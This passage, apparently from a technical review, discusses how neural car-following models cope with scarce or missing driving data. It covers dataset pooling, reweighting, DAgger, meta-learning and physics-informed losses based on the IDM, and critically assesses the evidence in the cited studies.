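The easiest way to get more real actions is to add another existing dataset. For example, highD has fast driving but lacks traffic jams, and the reverse is true of Interstate 80. Chen and colleagues used the same criteria to extract about 80,900 events from their five datasets, so the datasets are easy to merge.

If the datasets were simply merged, SPMD would supply 51% of the events, Lyft 30% and Interstate 80 only 2.4%. Each Interstate 80 event would need about 21 times the weight of an SPMD event for the two datasets to count equally. The modeller also has to convert all the recordings to the same sign convention, sampling rate and kind of smoothing. Otherwise, if most of the hard braking comes from the most heavily smoothed dataset, the network learns to brake too softly.

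Pooling datasets also mixes drivers from different countries, and a network trained with squared error averages their habits. An extra input that identifies the dataset prevents this, but it also lets the network learn separate behaviour for each dataset, so a response to stationary queues that appears in only one dataset may not carry over to the others.

Pooling datasets can supply a missing situation along with real drivers' responses to it, which few of the other remedies can do. But it doesn't help when every dataset lacks the same situation. All five have too few emergencies, and merging them does not restore the short events that the 15-second rule removed from each.

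### Reweighting rare situations

If a situation is rare but present in the training data, the modeller can make it count for more by repeating its examples (oversampling) or multiplying their errors in the loss (reweighting). For example, an adjustment to a network's weights might lower the squared error on hard-braking samples by 2 m²/s⁴ but raise it by 0.03 m²/s⁴ on all others. Training makes this adjustment only if it lowers the total loss.

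| Share of braking samples | Weight on each | Change from braking samples | Change from other samples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| 1% | 10 | −0.20 | +0.03 | −0.17 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| 0% | 10,000 | 0 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

At 1%, a weight of 10 reverses the outcome and the network learns to brake, but at 0% there are no examples to weight. *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (2021) makes the same distinction for regression in general, noting that a model has to interpolate or extrapolate where some target values have no data.

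Weights need an upper limit. *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) points out that if each weight is the inverse of how common the example is, weights approach infinity for very rare values. *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* smooths the counts before inverting them, so a braking rate with three examples gets a smaller weight if slightly gentler braking is common.

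*RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple recipe for weighting the training examples of driving networks that imitate recorded drivers. An example gets extra weight if, in the next five seconds, the driver brakes harder than 3 m/s² at any point, brakes harder than 1.5 m/s² for at least half a second, or slows by more than 30%. Launches from rest and other strong accelerations also get extra weight, so that the network doesn't learn to stop and then stay stopped. Rarer events get larger weights, up to 15. The researchers then rescale the weights to average 1, because otherwise the larger loss would act like a higher learning rate.

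They also made a second change, training the network to recognise traffic lights and stop lines. Together, the two changes slightly reduced the share of red lights at which the predicted path overshot the stop line, from 7.3% to 6.8%, but raised false stops at green lights from 3.2% to 3.9%. The second change alone raised false stops to 4.0%, so the reweighting probably did not cause the increase.

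Choosing weights by what the driver did can bias the network, however. Suppose that in some ordinary state 60% of drivers do not brake and 40% brake at 2 m/s², so the mean acceleration is −0.8 m/s². If the braking examples get ten times the weight, the prediction with the smallest squared error becomes −1.7 m/s², and the network brakes about twice as hard as the average driver. Choosing weights by the state, for example by audit cell or by the leader's deceleration, avoids this bias because all examples in the same state get the same weight.

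Long training can also cancel the effect of the weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affected classification networks early in training but mattered less as the networks came to fit all their examples. Weight decay restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated such experiments, with consistent results. The same reasoning applies to regression, because a network with zero error on every example has zero loss whatever the weights.

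Oversampling may add little if the loss already gives more weight to difficult examples. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a dataset in which only 6.2% of the scenarios involved a close leading vehicle. The main model used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already handles well, and duplicating the rare scenarios hardly helped it. Duplication did help a version without focal loss. The researchers balanced only the training set, which matters because duplicates in the test set would make the test easier.

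Neither method adds information to a dataset with only three emergency stops. If drivers' braking in such stops typically varies by 1 m/s², the average of three is uncertain by about 0.6 m/s², however heavily they are weighted. Reweighting gives rare samples more influence on training, but it only partly makes up for their small number.

### Invented states and their labels

To teach a network to recover from its own errors, the modeller can add slightly shifted copies of recorded states to the training data, each paired with an action. *Grasping with Chopsticks* (2020), a robotics study, adds random noise to the recorded states and reuses the recorded actions. This can work if the action is a target position, because moving towards the recorded target corrects the shift.

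When a modeller changes the gap in a training example, the correct acceleration usually changes too. For example, a driver follows steadily at 20 m/s with a gap of 22 m and an acceleration of zero. If the modeller changes the gap to 17 m but keeps the label at zero, the example trains the network to ignore a gap that is 5 m too short. In a linear model where the gaps vary independently of the other inputs, noise as large as the natural spread of the gaps halves the learned response to the gap, for example from 0.1 to 0.05 m/s² per metre. Augmentation meant to prevent drift would therefore make it worse.

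A better label leads back to the recorded trajectory. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), also about robots, computes such a path with a simple controller that returns without overshooting. Applied to the 17 m gap, the calculation gives a different label for each assumed speed of return:

| Time to recover 90% of the missing 5 m | Initial acceleration |
|---|---|
| 13 s | −0.45 m/s² |
| 8 s | −1.25 m/s² |
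| 4 s | −5 m/s² |

All three labels keep the simulated car from drifting, but the recording of steady driving contains no evidence about which one the driver would choose. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* limits accelerations to those in the recorded demonstrations. In car-following, this would rule out the implausible −5 m/s², but also any emergency stop harder than the recorded ones.

*CCIL* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) searches for an invented state from which the recorded action, or a slightly changed one, leads to a recorded state in a single step, so it doesn't have to assume a speed of return. It first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves, and it uses the labels only where small changes in state or action have small effects, which keeps the labels' error within known limits. Across 14 simulated tasks, including flying and car navigation, the method made cloned controllers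 more robust to disturbances.

In car-following, the update equations are known, so the search is easy, but it only finds states close to the recorded ones. If the action differs from the recorded one by 1 m/s² and the time step is 0.1 s, the invented state differs from the driver's actual state by only 0.1 m/s and half a centimetre. No acceleration can restore 5 m of gap in a tenth of a second. These labels may therefore help with small errors, but not with a gap that is much too short.

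Bansal and Krizhevsky (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, found that 30 million examples of ordinary driving were not enough for a network trained to imitate them to handle complex situations. They altered the expert's driving so that some examples ended in a collision or off the road, and added losses that penalised those outcomes. A car-following network could have a similar penalty for simulated gaps below zero. The penalty needs no labels, so it can cover situations missing from the data, but it trains the network only to avoid a crash, not to brake as a person would.

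### Simulated leaders and staged emergencies

To add an emergency stop to the training data, the modeller can replace a recorded leader with a simulated one that brakes at 6 m/s². The recorded follower's actions can't then be used as labels, because that driver was responding to a different leader. New actions could come from a language model or a formula such as the IDM. Mo and colleagues used the IDM to generate emergency-braking examples, although they capped the braking at 2 m/s². With either source, the network learns to copy the formula or language model instead of a human driver. Reinforcement learning can use randomly generated leaders and doesn't need labels, but it does need a reward.

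A larger simulation can also supply the surrounding traffic, but this traffic may become less realistic as the simulation runs. *REARL* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found this drift in a simulation set up to match real traffic. Even with a language model adjusting individual vehicles to correct it, the mean distance between vehicles had an average error of 84% in a test based on highD.

People driving in a simulator can supply the missing actions. For *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024), researchers programmed hazards into the CARLA simulator and randomly varied the trigger thresholds so that the events differed. After removing anomalies, they had 1,879 safety-critical events and more than 350,000 frames. The data include each driver's emergency manoeuvre, which gives modellers human responses to situations too dangerous to stage on a public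 road.

Drivers may still respond differently in a simulator than on the road. They face no risk of injury, many simulators do not reproduce the force of hard braking, and after a few hazards people start to expect the next one. A test track has real braking forces, but participants also know that something is about to happen. It therefore makes sense to compare simulator and road data in situations that both contain, such as moderate braking, before trusting the simulator for situations missing from the road data.

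*Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) explains that its researchers made new recordings instead of using highD because it is hard to tell from public data whether a driver braked for safety or for some other reason. In their six scenarios, a controller followed the leader, and participants could intervene only by braking. The scenarios differed in how hard the leader braked and how closely the controller followed. Nine participants at about 40 seconds per scenario makes roughly 36 minutes of data. This is enough to study when those nine people intervene, but nine is fewer than the 20 drivers per cell suggested earlier as a possible minimum.

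### Asking an expert about the network's own mistakes

Random shifts may produce states that the network never reaches, and miss those it does. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell let the network find the states itself. Their method, Dataset Aggregation or DAgger, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the expert's demonstrations.
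2. Let the network drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would be right in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again, and repeat from step 2.

If a network follows too closely and reaches a gap of 15 m where the recorded drivers kept 22 m, the next round of training includes the expert's action at 15 m. Ross and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this makes the extra cost grow in proportion to the run length T instead of T². The bound is roughly u × T × ε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the network itself reaches, and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. In the earlier example with T = 150 and ε = 0.001, the worst case was 22.5 for plain cloning and would be 0.75 for this method with u = 5 and the same ε.

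DAgger is hard to apply to car-following because it requires an expert who can say what to do in the states the model reaches. Modellers can't ask the drivers filmed for NGSIM in 2005 what they would have done at 15 m. They could recruit new drivers, but people are not good at labelling states they did not reach through their own driving. Few drivers could say whether a situation calls for braking at 1.5 or 2.5 m/s², and while driving they adjust the pedal as they feel its effect.

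Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested this with ten people who taught a robot to separate an object from a cluster. With 60 trajectories, robots that learned from ordinary demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time, while those that learned from DAgger-style corrections succeeded 40% of the time. The participants had trouble giving corrections afterwards because they could not see what effect the corrections had. In simulations with a perfect expert, DAgger had a clear advantage for simple linear models but almost none for models flexible enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour. The result for flexible models assumes plenty of data, which someone with a gap in the recordings does not have.

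*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) describes handing control back to the person as an alternative. In a driving simulator, the network could drive until the participant feels uncomfortable and takes over. The participant's driving then provides the labels, including how to recover from a gap that is too short. The method is well suited to correcting drift. It also covers emergencies if the simulated leaders brake hard, though a person who suddenly takes over may react differently from one who was driving all along.

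### Pre-training and fine-tuning

When there are few recordings of a driver or type of vehicle, the modeller can first train the network on data from a larger group, then continue training on the scarce recordings, usually with smaller updates. A few minutes of driving may be enough for this second stage because it only has to adjust behaviour the network has already learned.

Zhou, Wan and Zhu (2022), in *Transfer Learning Based Long Short-Term Memory Car-Following Model for Adaptive Cruise Control*, did this for cars with adaptive cruise control, for which public recordings were scarce. They took features from a large open dataset of human drivers and fitted the LSTM to the cruise-control data. They also added a layer to align the two kinds of data, because people and cruise controllers drive differently. Their model was more accurate than models trained only on cruise-control data and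 than simpler forms of transfer, so the alignment probably helped beyond the benefit of the extra data.

Pre-training data can also come from outside traffic. *Explore the Use of Time Series Foundation Model for Car-Following Behavior Analysis* (2025) used Chronos, a general forecasting model trained on time series from many fields. Its root-mean-square error in predicting the follower's acceleration was 0.60 without training on car-following and 0.53 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.80 for the IDM. But Chronos forecasts a series from its own past values, and some of its advantage may come from copying earlier accelerations. So the result is weak evidence that the model could control a simulated car.

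Fine-tuning can also damage what the network learned before. For example, suppose the linear follower from earlier is pre-trained to k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.5, s₀ = 2 m and T = 1 s, and the new driver's only recording shows steady following at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m. The pre-trained model's target gap at that speed is 22 m, so it predicts an acceleration of 0.8 m/s² where the driver's was zero. Raising T to 1.4 s would be a sensible correction. Lowering k₁ to zero would fit the recording equally well, but the follower would then no longer respond to its gap.

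Plain gradient descent takes the second route because the loss is more sensitive to k₁ than to T in this example. Training ends with k₁ near zero and T at about 1.01 s. The model appears to fit the new driver's data perfectly, but it has lost a response it learned from other drivers. In a real network, the outcome depends on how the weights are scaled, but the recording still provides no reason to prefer the sensible correction.

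*Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions* (2024) shows such forgetting in a model that predicts vehicles' paths. The fully fine-tuned version did best on the new dataset but failed at an intersection from its original data. Mixing some of the original examples into the fine-tuning data, or adjusting only part of the network, reduces the risk. A modeller should also repeat the braking tests after fine-tuning, since the new recordings may not reveal any forgetting.

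For a driver with very few recordings, it may be safer to choose an existing model than to train one. In *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022) grouped drivers by preferences inferred from naturalistic data and assigned each new driver to the most similar group. With fewer than ten events per driver, they predicted the driving style with 85.7% accuracy. The group's recordings can then stand in for situations missing from the new driver's own data, assuming that drivers with similar following styles also brake similarly.

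### Learning to adapt quickly

Ordinary pre-training looks for the network that fits the existing drivers best on average, while meta-learning looks for the one that fits each driver best after a little further training. These two networks can differ considerably. Suppose driver A keeps a time headway of 1 s, and driver B keeps one of 2 s and drives twice as fast. The same headway error then gives four times the squared gap error for B. If T is the model's headway in seconds, the losses in suitable units are (T − 1)² for A and 4 × (T − 2)² for B. Each driver's model then takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1.

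| Starting value of T | Total loss before the step | A's headway after it | B's headway after it | Total loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 s (pre-training) | 0.80 | 1.64 s | 1.96 s | 0.42 |
| 1.2 s (meta-learning) | 2.60 | 1.16 s | 1.84 s | 0.13 |

The meta-learned starting value fits worse at first but better after one step. B's loss is steep, so one step corrects most of the error there, and starting nearer to A gives a better fit after that step. With enough data and many steps, both starting values would lead to the same result.

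*MetaFollower* applies this idea to the Shanghai recordings, with 3,050 events from 44 drivers. It treats each driver as a separate task and divides that driver's events into a support set, used for adapting, and a query set, used for checking the adapted model. For the 33 training drivers, it repeats these steps:

1. Start from shared weights θ.
2. For each driver i, adapt the weights to the support set (the inner update): θᵢ = θ − α × gradient of the support loss.
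3. Measure how well each adapted network θᵢ predicts that driver's query set.
4. Change the shared weights so that the adapted networks do better (the outer update): θ ← θ − β × gradient of the summed query losses.

Here α and β are learning rates, and the inner update can have several steps. Adapting the model to a new driver requires only the inner update, starting from the final θ.

The network, an LSTM, outputs values for the IDM's parameters within physically reasonable limits, and the IDM uses them to compute the acceleration. The values can change from moment to moment, so a driver's desired headway can shrink in heavy traffic, but the IDM's braking term still applies even if the LSTM's output is poor.

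The following results are for the 11 drivers not used in training. The gap errors are converted to metres.

| Model | Gap error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 5.4 m | 0 |
| LSTM trained only on the new drivers | 5.2 m | 34 |
| LSTM, pre-trained and fine-tuned | 4.1 m | 15 |
| LSTM with meta-learning | 3.8 m | 11 |
| LSTM and IDM, no meta-learning | 3.7 m | 4 |
| MetaFollower (LSTM and IDM with meta-learning) | 3.3 m | 0 |

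Ordinary pre-training reduced the squared gap error the most, by 37%. Meta-learning reduced it by a further 13% for the plain LSTM and by 22% for the combined model. The collision rates imply about 609 test events, so the drop from 15 collisions to 11 could easily be chance, and even the drop from 4 to none is weak evidence. Adding the IDM to the fine-tuned LSTM seems to have prevented more crashes than meta-learning did, although it is unclear from the paper whether the combined model without meta-learning had the same pre-training.

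*MetaFollower* says it can adapt to a new driver from "only a few" trajectories but never gives a minimum. If a third of each new driver's events were used for adaptation, as the paper describes, that would be about 28 events for the average driver, or at least seven minutes of following. The paper also mentions a ratio of 1:3, which would make it about 18 events. It did not test how the error grows with fewer events, or report results for an IDM calibrated separately to each new driver's events, which would be the natural baseline for a model based on the IDM.

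All 44 drivers come from the same study, and their driving appears to have been calm, since the paper's category for "aggressive" deceleration starts at 0.39 m/s². Meta-learning therefore addresses the shortage of samples from one driver. If none of the 33 training drivers made an emergency stop, the starting weights were not trained on one, and the new driver's 28 events are unlikely to include one.

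### Predicting a driver's response from other situations

Sometimes a situation is missing for one driver but present for others. In *Cross-Scenario Controller Parameter Transformation from Real-World Driving Data through Flow Matching*, Zink, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) predict how such a driver would change between two situations from how other drivers change. For each approach to a slower leader, they fit k₁ and k₂ in the linear follower from earlier, with s₀ set to zero. Slow approaches start with a closing speed of 4 to 5 m/s, and fast ones with 8 to 12 m/s.

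An earlier method added the same average shift to every driver's k₁ and k₂. Zink and colleagues instead train a network to move each point in the plane of k₁ and k₂ from the slow distribution to the fast one, so different kinds of drivers can change differently. The network trains on pairs of slow and fast points and learns the direction from one to the other. For a new driver, it starts at the slow point and follows the learned directions in small steps. The predicted distribution was about six times closer to the measured one than the distribution predicted by the average shift.

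A small distance between distributions means that the predicted values are about right for the group as a whole, but not necessarily for each person. The Volkswagen data came from more than 170 drivers, but the researchers kept only the six with the most approaches. The situations are also mild, since a driver closing at 12 m/s from the starting distance of 120 m needs to decelerate at only 0.6 m/s² to avoid contact. The method can fill a gap in one driver's data only if other drivers' recordings contain the missing situation.

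### Simpler learners for small datasets

With only a few hundred events, a model that needs less data may do better than a network that borrows from other drivers. The IDM, with five parameters, is one option. Gradient boosting is more flexible. It fits a small decision tree to the data, fits another to the remaining errors, and repeats this many times, adding the trees' predictions together. A tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions sorts the states into at most eight groups and predicts one value for each. With 1,000 samples, each group has at least 125 on average, so the noise in individual samples mostly cancels.

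Lou, Li and Lu (2022), in *Car-following behavior modeling driven by small data sets*, developed a model of this kind using what they call a mnemonic version of extreme gradient boosting. But some alternatives to neural networks need a lot of data. *Analyzing Car-Following Behavior Using an Empirical Prior Statistical Learning Framework* describes Gaussian process regression as needing extensive, high-quality recordings, while the IDM works with limited and noisy ones.

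Tree models can't supply a missing situation either, because their predictions stay constant beyond the most extreme recorded values. If the fastest approach in the data had a closing speed of 5 m/s and the driver braked at 3 m/s², a tree model would also brake at about 3 m/s² when closing at 12 m/s. Avoiding a collision from 20 m away would take 3.6 m/s², so the simulated car would hit its leader at about 5 m/s. This failure is at least easy to predict, whereas a neural network trained on the same data might brake harder, less hard, or not at all.

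## Building traffic theory into the network

A formula such as the IDM gives an acceleration for every combination of speed, gap and closing speed, including combinations nobody has recorded. It can therefore provide training labels for made-up traffic states, which have no recorded acceleration. The best-known way to use such a formula is the physics-informed network, which includes it in the training loss. The term "physics" is used loosely here, because the IDM describes what drivers want rather than a law of nature.

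### A loss for states that nobody recorded

Mo and colleagues train an ordinary network on two sets of states at once. One set holds recorded states with the accelerations that followed them. The other holds collocation states, for which nobody observed an acceleration. The modeller picks these from the whole range of possible speeds, gaps and closing speeds, at random or on a grid, and the formula supplies an acceleration for each. The loss is

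loss = α × data loss + (1 − α) × formula loss

The data loss is the usual mean squared error on the recorded states, and the formula loss compares the network with the formula at the collocation states:

formula loss = (1 / M) × Σ (f(zⱼ) − g(zⱼ))²

Here f is the network, g is the formula, and the zⱼ are the M collocation states. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and α = 1 gives plain behavioural cloning. After training, the modeller discards the formula and uses the network alone.

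Suppose a network has seen only steady following and outputs zero acceleration when the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a leader at 15 m/s. The IDM in the earlier example brakes at 3.1 m/s² in that state. If this is one of 20 collocation states and α is 0.7, the error adds 0.3 × 3.1² / 20, or about 0.14, to the loss. The ten hard-braking samples in the commuter's recordings added only 0.0009, so training now pushes the network much more strongly toward braking.

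All collocation states go into the training set, while early stopping and the final score use only recorded data. If the recordings contain no emergency stops, failing to learn the formula's emergency braking does not increase the network's validation error. A modeller who picks α by validation error therefore tunes it for situations like those in the recordings, where the formula matters least.

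### Fitting the formula before or during training

Mo and colleagues compare two ways of setting the formula's parameters. In the first, they calibrate the formula on the training data and then hold it fixed. In the second, they train the network's weights and the formula's parameters together. The formula's parameters appear only in the formula loss, so in joint training the recorded accelerations affect them indirectly, by changing the network's predictions, which the formula is adjusted to match. For joint training, Mo and colleagues give the formula's parameters a learning rate 100 times the network's and cap their gradients, because some parameters otherwise jump to impossible values.

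On synthetic data, where the true parameter values are known, joint training needed a few hundred samples to recover them. With 20 samples, the estimated minimum gap was 0.62 m instead of 2 m, and the estimated maximum acceleration was 19% too high. With 400 samples, the estimated gap was 1.82 m, and the estimated maximum acceleration was within 1% of the true value.

On recordings from US 101, joint training gave physics-informed networks a smaller one-step error than calibrating the formula first. This was true for the IDM and two other formulas, but there was little difference for the optimal velocity model, in which the driver accelerates or brakes towards a target speed that depends on the gap.

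### Results with few samples

For the synthetic tests, Mo and colleagues generated trajectories with the IDM, added noise, and sorted them into accelerating, decelerating, cruising and emergency-braking regimes. The leader always drove at a constant speed. They trained a separate network for each regime on 20 to 1,000 samples and tested it in the same regime. Averaged over these training sizes, the formula loss reduced the mean squared error by 16.8% for emergency braking and 1.3% for cruising. Cruising is easy to learn without the formula because the correct acceleration is always zero.

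The test favoured the formula because the same IDM, with the same parameters, had generated the data. No formula describes real drivers that well. Mo and colleagues also tried α values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 and called the one with the lowest test error optimal. Since α = 1 is the plain network, this comparison can hardly favour the plain network, and the selection alone could produce a gain of 1.3%. The larger gain for emergency braking is harder to explain by selection.

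For the tests on US 101, they calibrated two formulas to every car-following case and kept the 50 cases with the most similar parameters, which contained about 45,000 time steps. They trained the networks on 5 to 100 of those time steps. The physics-informed networks had the largest advantage over the plain network with the fewest samples. As samples were added, the gap narrowed and the best α rose. In the example trajectories they plot, α is 0.1 with 10 samples and 0.4 with 50. Fifty repetitions with different random samples showed the same pattern, as did a test on Interstate 80.

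The advantage was larger when the models simulated whole trajectories and the formula had also been calibrated on whole trajectories. For simulating drivers, this result matters more than the one-step result.

In the one-step test, the IDM alone did worse than the plain network, which has about 330,000 weights, even when the network was trained on only five samples. This is odd, because a formula with five parameters should do better with so little data. Early stopping may explain part of it. The validation set was a quarter of the data, and if it stayed that size when the training set was reduced, the plain network could use some 11,000 recorded samples to decide when to stop training, which someone with only five samples could not do.

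Mo and colleagues also replaced the feedforward network with an LSTM. With three seconds of history, the physics-informed LSTM did worse than the physics-informed feedforward network. With one second, it did better only when it had more than 10 samples, and clearly better only above 25. A more complex network still needs more data, even with a formula loss.

The choice of formula also mattered below about 50 samples. Pairing the network with the IDM worked better there than pairing it with the alternatives, because the IDM fitted the drivers better on its own. With more samples, the difference faded.

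Rahmani and colleagues write that this work shows that physics-informed networks substantially outperform both pure formulas and pure networks, particularly when samples are limited. The experiments support this claim for limited samples, but they do not test how the networks perform in situations missing from the training data. In the synthetic tests, no network had to drive in a regime it had not trained on. Mo and colleagues write that they deliberately kept training and test data alike to avoid the complication of a shift between them. The motorway tests drew training and test samples at random from the same 50 similar trajectories.

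### Collisions on unfamiliar recordings

The cross-dataset comparison by Wang and colleagues comes closer to answering that question. They trained a physics-informed network, which combines the IDM with a plain network, on each of three datasets and tested it on all three. The table uses the same aggregated error as before, by which an IDM fitted separately to each dataset has an error of 5.3 m.

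| Training recordings | Aggregated error | Change from plain network | Collisions | Change from plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM I-80 | 9.3 m | +21% | 108 | −28% |
| NGSIM US-101 | 7.4 m | −9% | 76 | −40% |
| highD | 8.5 m | −25% | 162 | −35% |

The formula loss removed about a third of the collisions and reduced the average error over the three training sets from 9.1 to 8.4 m. But 346 collisions remained, while the IDMs fitted to the same three datasets caused none in the same tests. The networks trained with the formula evidently did not fully learn its braking behavior.

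The formula loss is an average over separate points, so it can be low even when the network is far from the formula in some states. Mo and colleagues used at most 180 collocation states in their synthetic tests. Spread evenly over speed, gap and closing speed, 180 states would give fewer than six values of each, so with gaps up to 100 m, neighbouring gap values would be nearly 20 m apart. The formula loss does not check the network's output between these points. Averaging can also hide a large error at one of them. A network that is wrong by 5 m/s² in one state out of 180 and right in the rest has a formula loss of 0.14, the same as a network that is wrong by a harmless 0.37 m/s² in every state.

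Adding more collocation states would help and takes almost no effort. A modeller could draw 100,000 of them, mostly from dangerous situations, and then check the trained network against the formula on new states. This would not guarantee anything, but it would show the modeller where the network and the formula disagree.

The errors in gap probably have another cause. A formula calibrated on narrow data gives poor labels outside them. With 100 samples from US 101, the joint training of Mo and colleagues arrived at an IDM with a desired speed of 16.8 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 0.43 m/s². They consider the parameters realistic, and for drivers in a traffic jam the desired speed may be. But on an empty road at 30 m/s, this IDM brakes at

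0.43 × [1 − (30 / 16.8)⁴] ≈ −4 m/s²

Training on a collocation state at 30 m/s would therefore teach the network to brake hard on an open motorway. As with incomplete recordings, the remedy is to set by hand any parameter that the data do not determine, before using the formula to make labels.

Of the three datasets Wang and colleagues trained on, Interstate 80 produced the IDM that transferred best but the physics-informed network that transferred worst, and the reverse was true for US 101. Three training sets are too few to read much into this, especially since results from single training runs vary, but the pattern suggests that the quality of the formula is only part of the explanation.

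### How much weight to give the formula

Giving the formula too much weight can be worse than giving it none. Wang and Feng (2022), in *IDM-Follower*, trained a recurrent network to produce eight seconds of the follower's positions from the leader's trajectory. Their loss has two parts, which measure the distance of the whole predicted trajectory from the recorded one and from the one the IDM produces. They used recordings from Lankershim Boulevard, a Los Angeles street with traffic lights, and added artificial GPS errors averaging about 1.8, 5.6 or 10.5 m to the training data. The table gives the position error in metres on the clean data.

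| Share of the IDM in the loss | Small GPS errors | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 3.5 | 6.1 | 12.8 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
| 70% | 6.7 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| IDM alone | 5.8 | 5.7 | 12.9 |
| 30%, less accurate IDM parameters | 4.0 | 6.0 | 13.8 |

Giving the IDM formula a 30% share did not improve the network when GPS errors were small, but otherwise reduced its error by 8% to 9%. With a second, less accurate set of IDM parameters from the literature, even a 30% share made the network less accurate than it was without the formula at two of the three noise levels.

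The result in the 70% row is strange because it is worse than both the network alone and the IDM alone. The IDM's errors don't explain this, since a trajectory between two others cannot be further from the truth than both of them. Combining two parts in the loss may have made training harder.

Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Traffic Flow Modeling*, object to the weighted sum itself for two reasons. The more serious is that some compromises between the two losses can't be reached with any choice of weights. The other is that searching for good weights is slow. They estimate that two weights that can each take 100 values would require 10,000 training runs, but this is exaggerated, since only the ratio of the weights matters and Mo and colleagues managed with four values.

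At each step, their alternative treats the two losses separately and looks for a change in the network's weights that lowers both. Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient of the data loss is (4, 1), and the gradient of the formula loss is (−1, 1). An equal mix of the gradients is (1.5, 1), and a small step in the opposite direction lowers the data loss but raises the formula loss. A mix of 20% data gradient and 80% formula gradient is (0, 1), the shortest vector that any mix can produce. A small step in the opposite direction from this vector lowers both losses equally. Training stops when no direction lowers both losses.

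Lei and colleagues report that these methods significantly outperformed the weighted sum in their car-following test, although elsewhere they describe the overall accuracy as comparable or slightly better. The modeller no longer has to search for α, but the methods can't correct a bad formula, and the formula loss is still an average over points.

### Learning only what the formula gets wrong

A different approach keeps the formula in the finished model. Long, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Physics Enhanced Residual Learning (PERL) Framework for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, first calibrate a formula on the training data. They then subtract its predictions from the recorded accelerations and train a network on the differences, which statisticians call residuals. The model's output is the sum:

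acceleration = formula(state) + network(state)

Because the network starts from a reasonable prediction, it should need less training data. In a test on 20,000 samples from US 101, a model combining a traffic formula with an LSTM predicted best when training data were scarce, and it needed fewer weights than the alternatives for similar accuracy. The result held with other formulas, including the IDM.

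The physics-informed network that Long and colleagues used for comparison was weaker than the one described above, because its formula loss was computed on recorded states instead of collocation states. If a driver braked at 2 m/s² in some state, the formula gives 3 m/s² and α is 0.7, the loss is lowest when the network outputs braking at 2.3 m/s². Training therefore only averages the formula with the driver's behaviour in recorded states, and the network learns nothing about situations missing from the data. Long and colleagues are right that this pulls predictions towards a less accurate formula, but their criticism applies less to a loss on unrecorded states.

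Their main formula is also a poor fallback. It is a variant of Newell's model in which the follower copies the acceleration of a vehicle ahead after a delay. It reproduces how braking passes back through a queue, but it doesn't correct a gap that is too short. The IDM would be a safer base for a simulated driver that may enter unfamiliar states.

Even when the network only corrects the IDM, its correction can be wrong where there are no data. Suppose the recordings contain closing speeds up to 2 m/s, and the driver brakes less than the IDM by 0.3 m/s² for each 1 m/s of closing speed. The network learns this and happens to extrapolate it linearly. If the car is then travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m behind a leader at 10 m/s, the IDM from the earlier example brakes at 3.2 m/s². The network reduces this by 3 m/s², so the car brakes at only 0.2 m/s², although it needs 1 m/s² to avoid contact. The IDM's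 braking grows as the gap shrinks, so the car would probably still avoid a crash, but by braking late and abruptly. Capping the correction, for instance at 1 m/s² in either direction, would limit how far the car's braking can depart from the IDM's.

The error left for the network to correct depends on whether a person or an automated system is driving. *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning* (2025) tests the idea on automated cars following another vehicle on a Swedish test track. The calibrated IDM alone had a mean squared acceleration error of 0.048 m²/s⁴, compared with 0.90 for human drivers on Interstate 80 in the earlier comparison. The smoothing surely differs too, but a result on automated followers is weak evidence about the IDM's residuals for human drivers.

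A Gaussian process solves the problem of corrections outside the data in a more principled way. *Analyzing Car-Following Behavior Using an Empirical Prior Statistical Learning Framework* uses the calibrated IDM as the process's prior mean, the prediction it makes before seeing any data. Each recorded state then pulls the prediction towards what the driver did, with a strength that depends on the distance *r* between the new state and the recorded one:

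strength = exp(−r² / (2 × θ²))

The length scale θ is fitted to the data. A recorded state has about 1% of its full influence at a distance of 3θ. By construction, the model therefore returns to the IDM far from all recorded states, unlike an ordinary neural network.

However, the paper's evidence is thin. It covers five vehicles from Interstate 80, with a separate model for each, and appears to score every model on the trajectory used to fit it. Acceleration errors were 0.09 to 0.40 m/s² with the IDM as the prior, compared with 0.95 to 1.29 m/s² for the IDM alone. Part of this difference comes from calibrating the IDM on gaps but judging it on accelerations.

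A Gaussian process without the IDM did well on most of the vehicles, but for one whose leader left the lane, its error was 2.68 m/s², more than twice the IDM's. This may be because such a model reverts to predicting zero in unfamiliar states.

The method scales poorly because the standard version stores a number for every pair of samples. Mo and colleagues' 45,000 time steps would require storing two billion numbers. The method is suited to datasets with a few minutes of driving.

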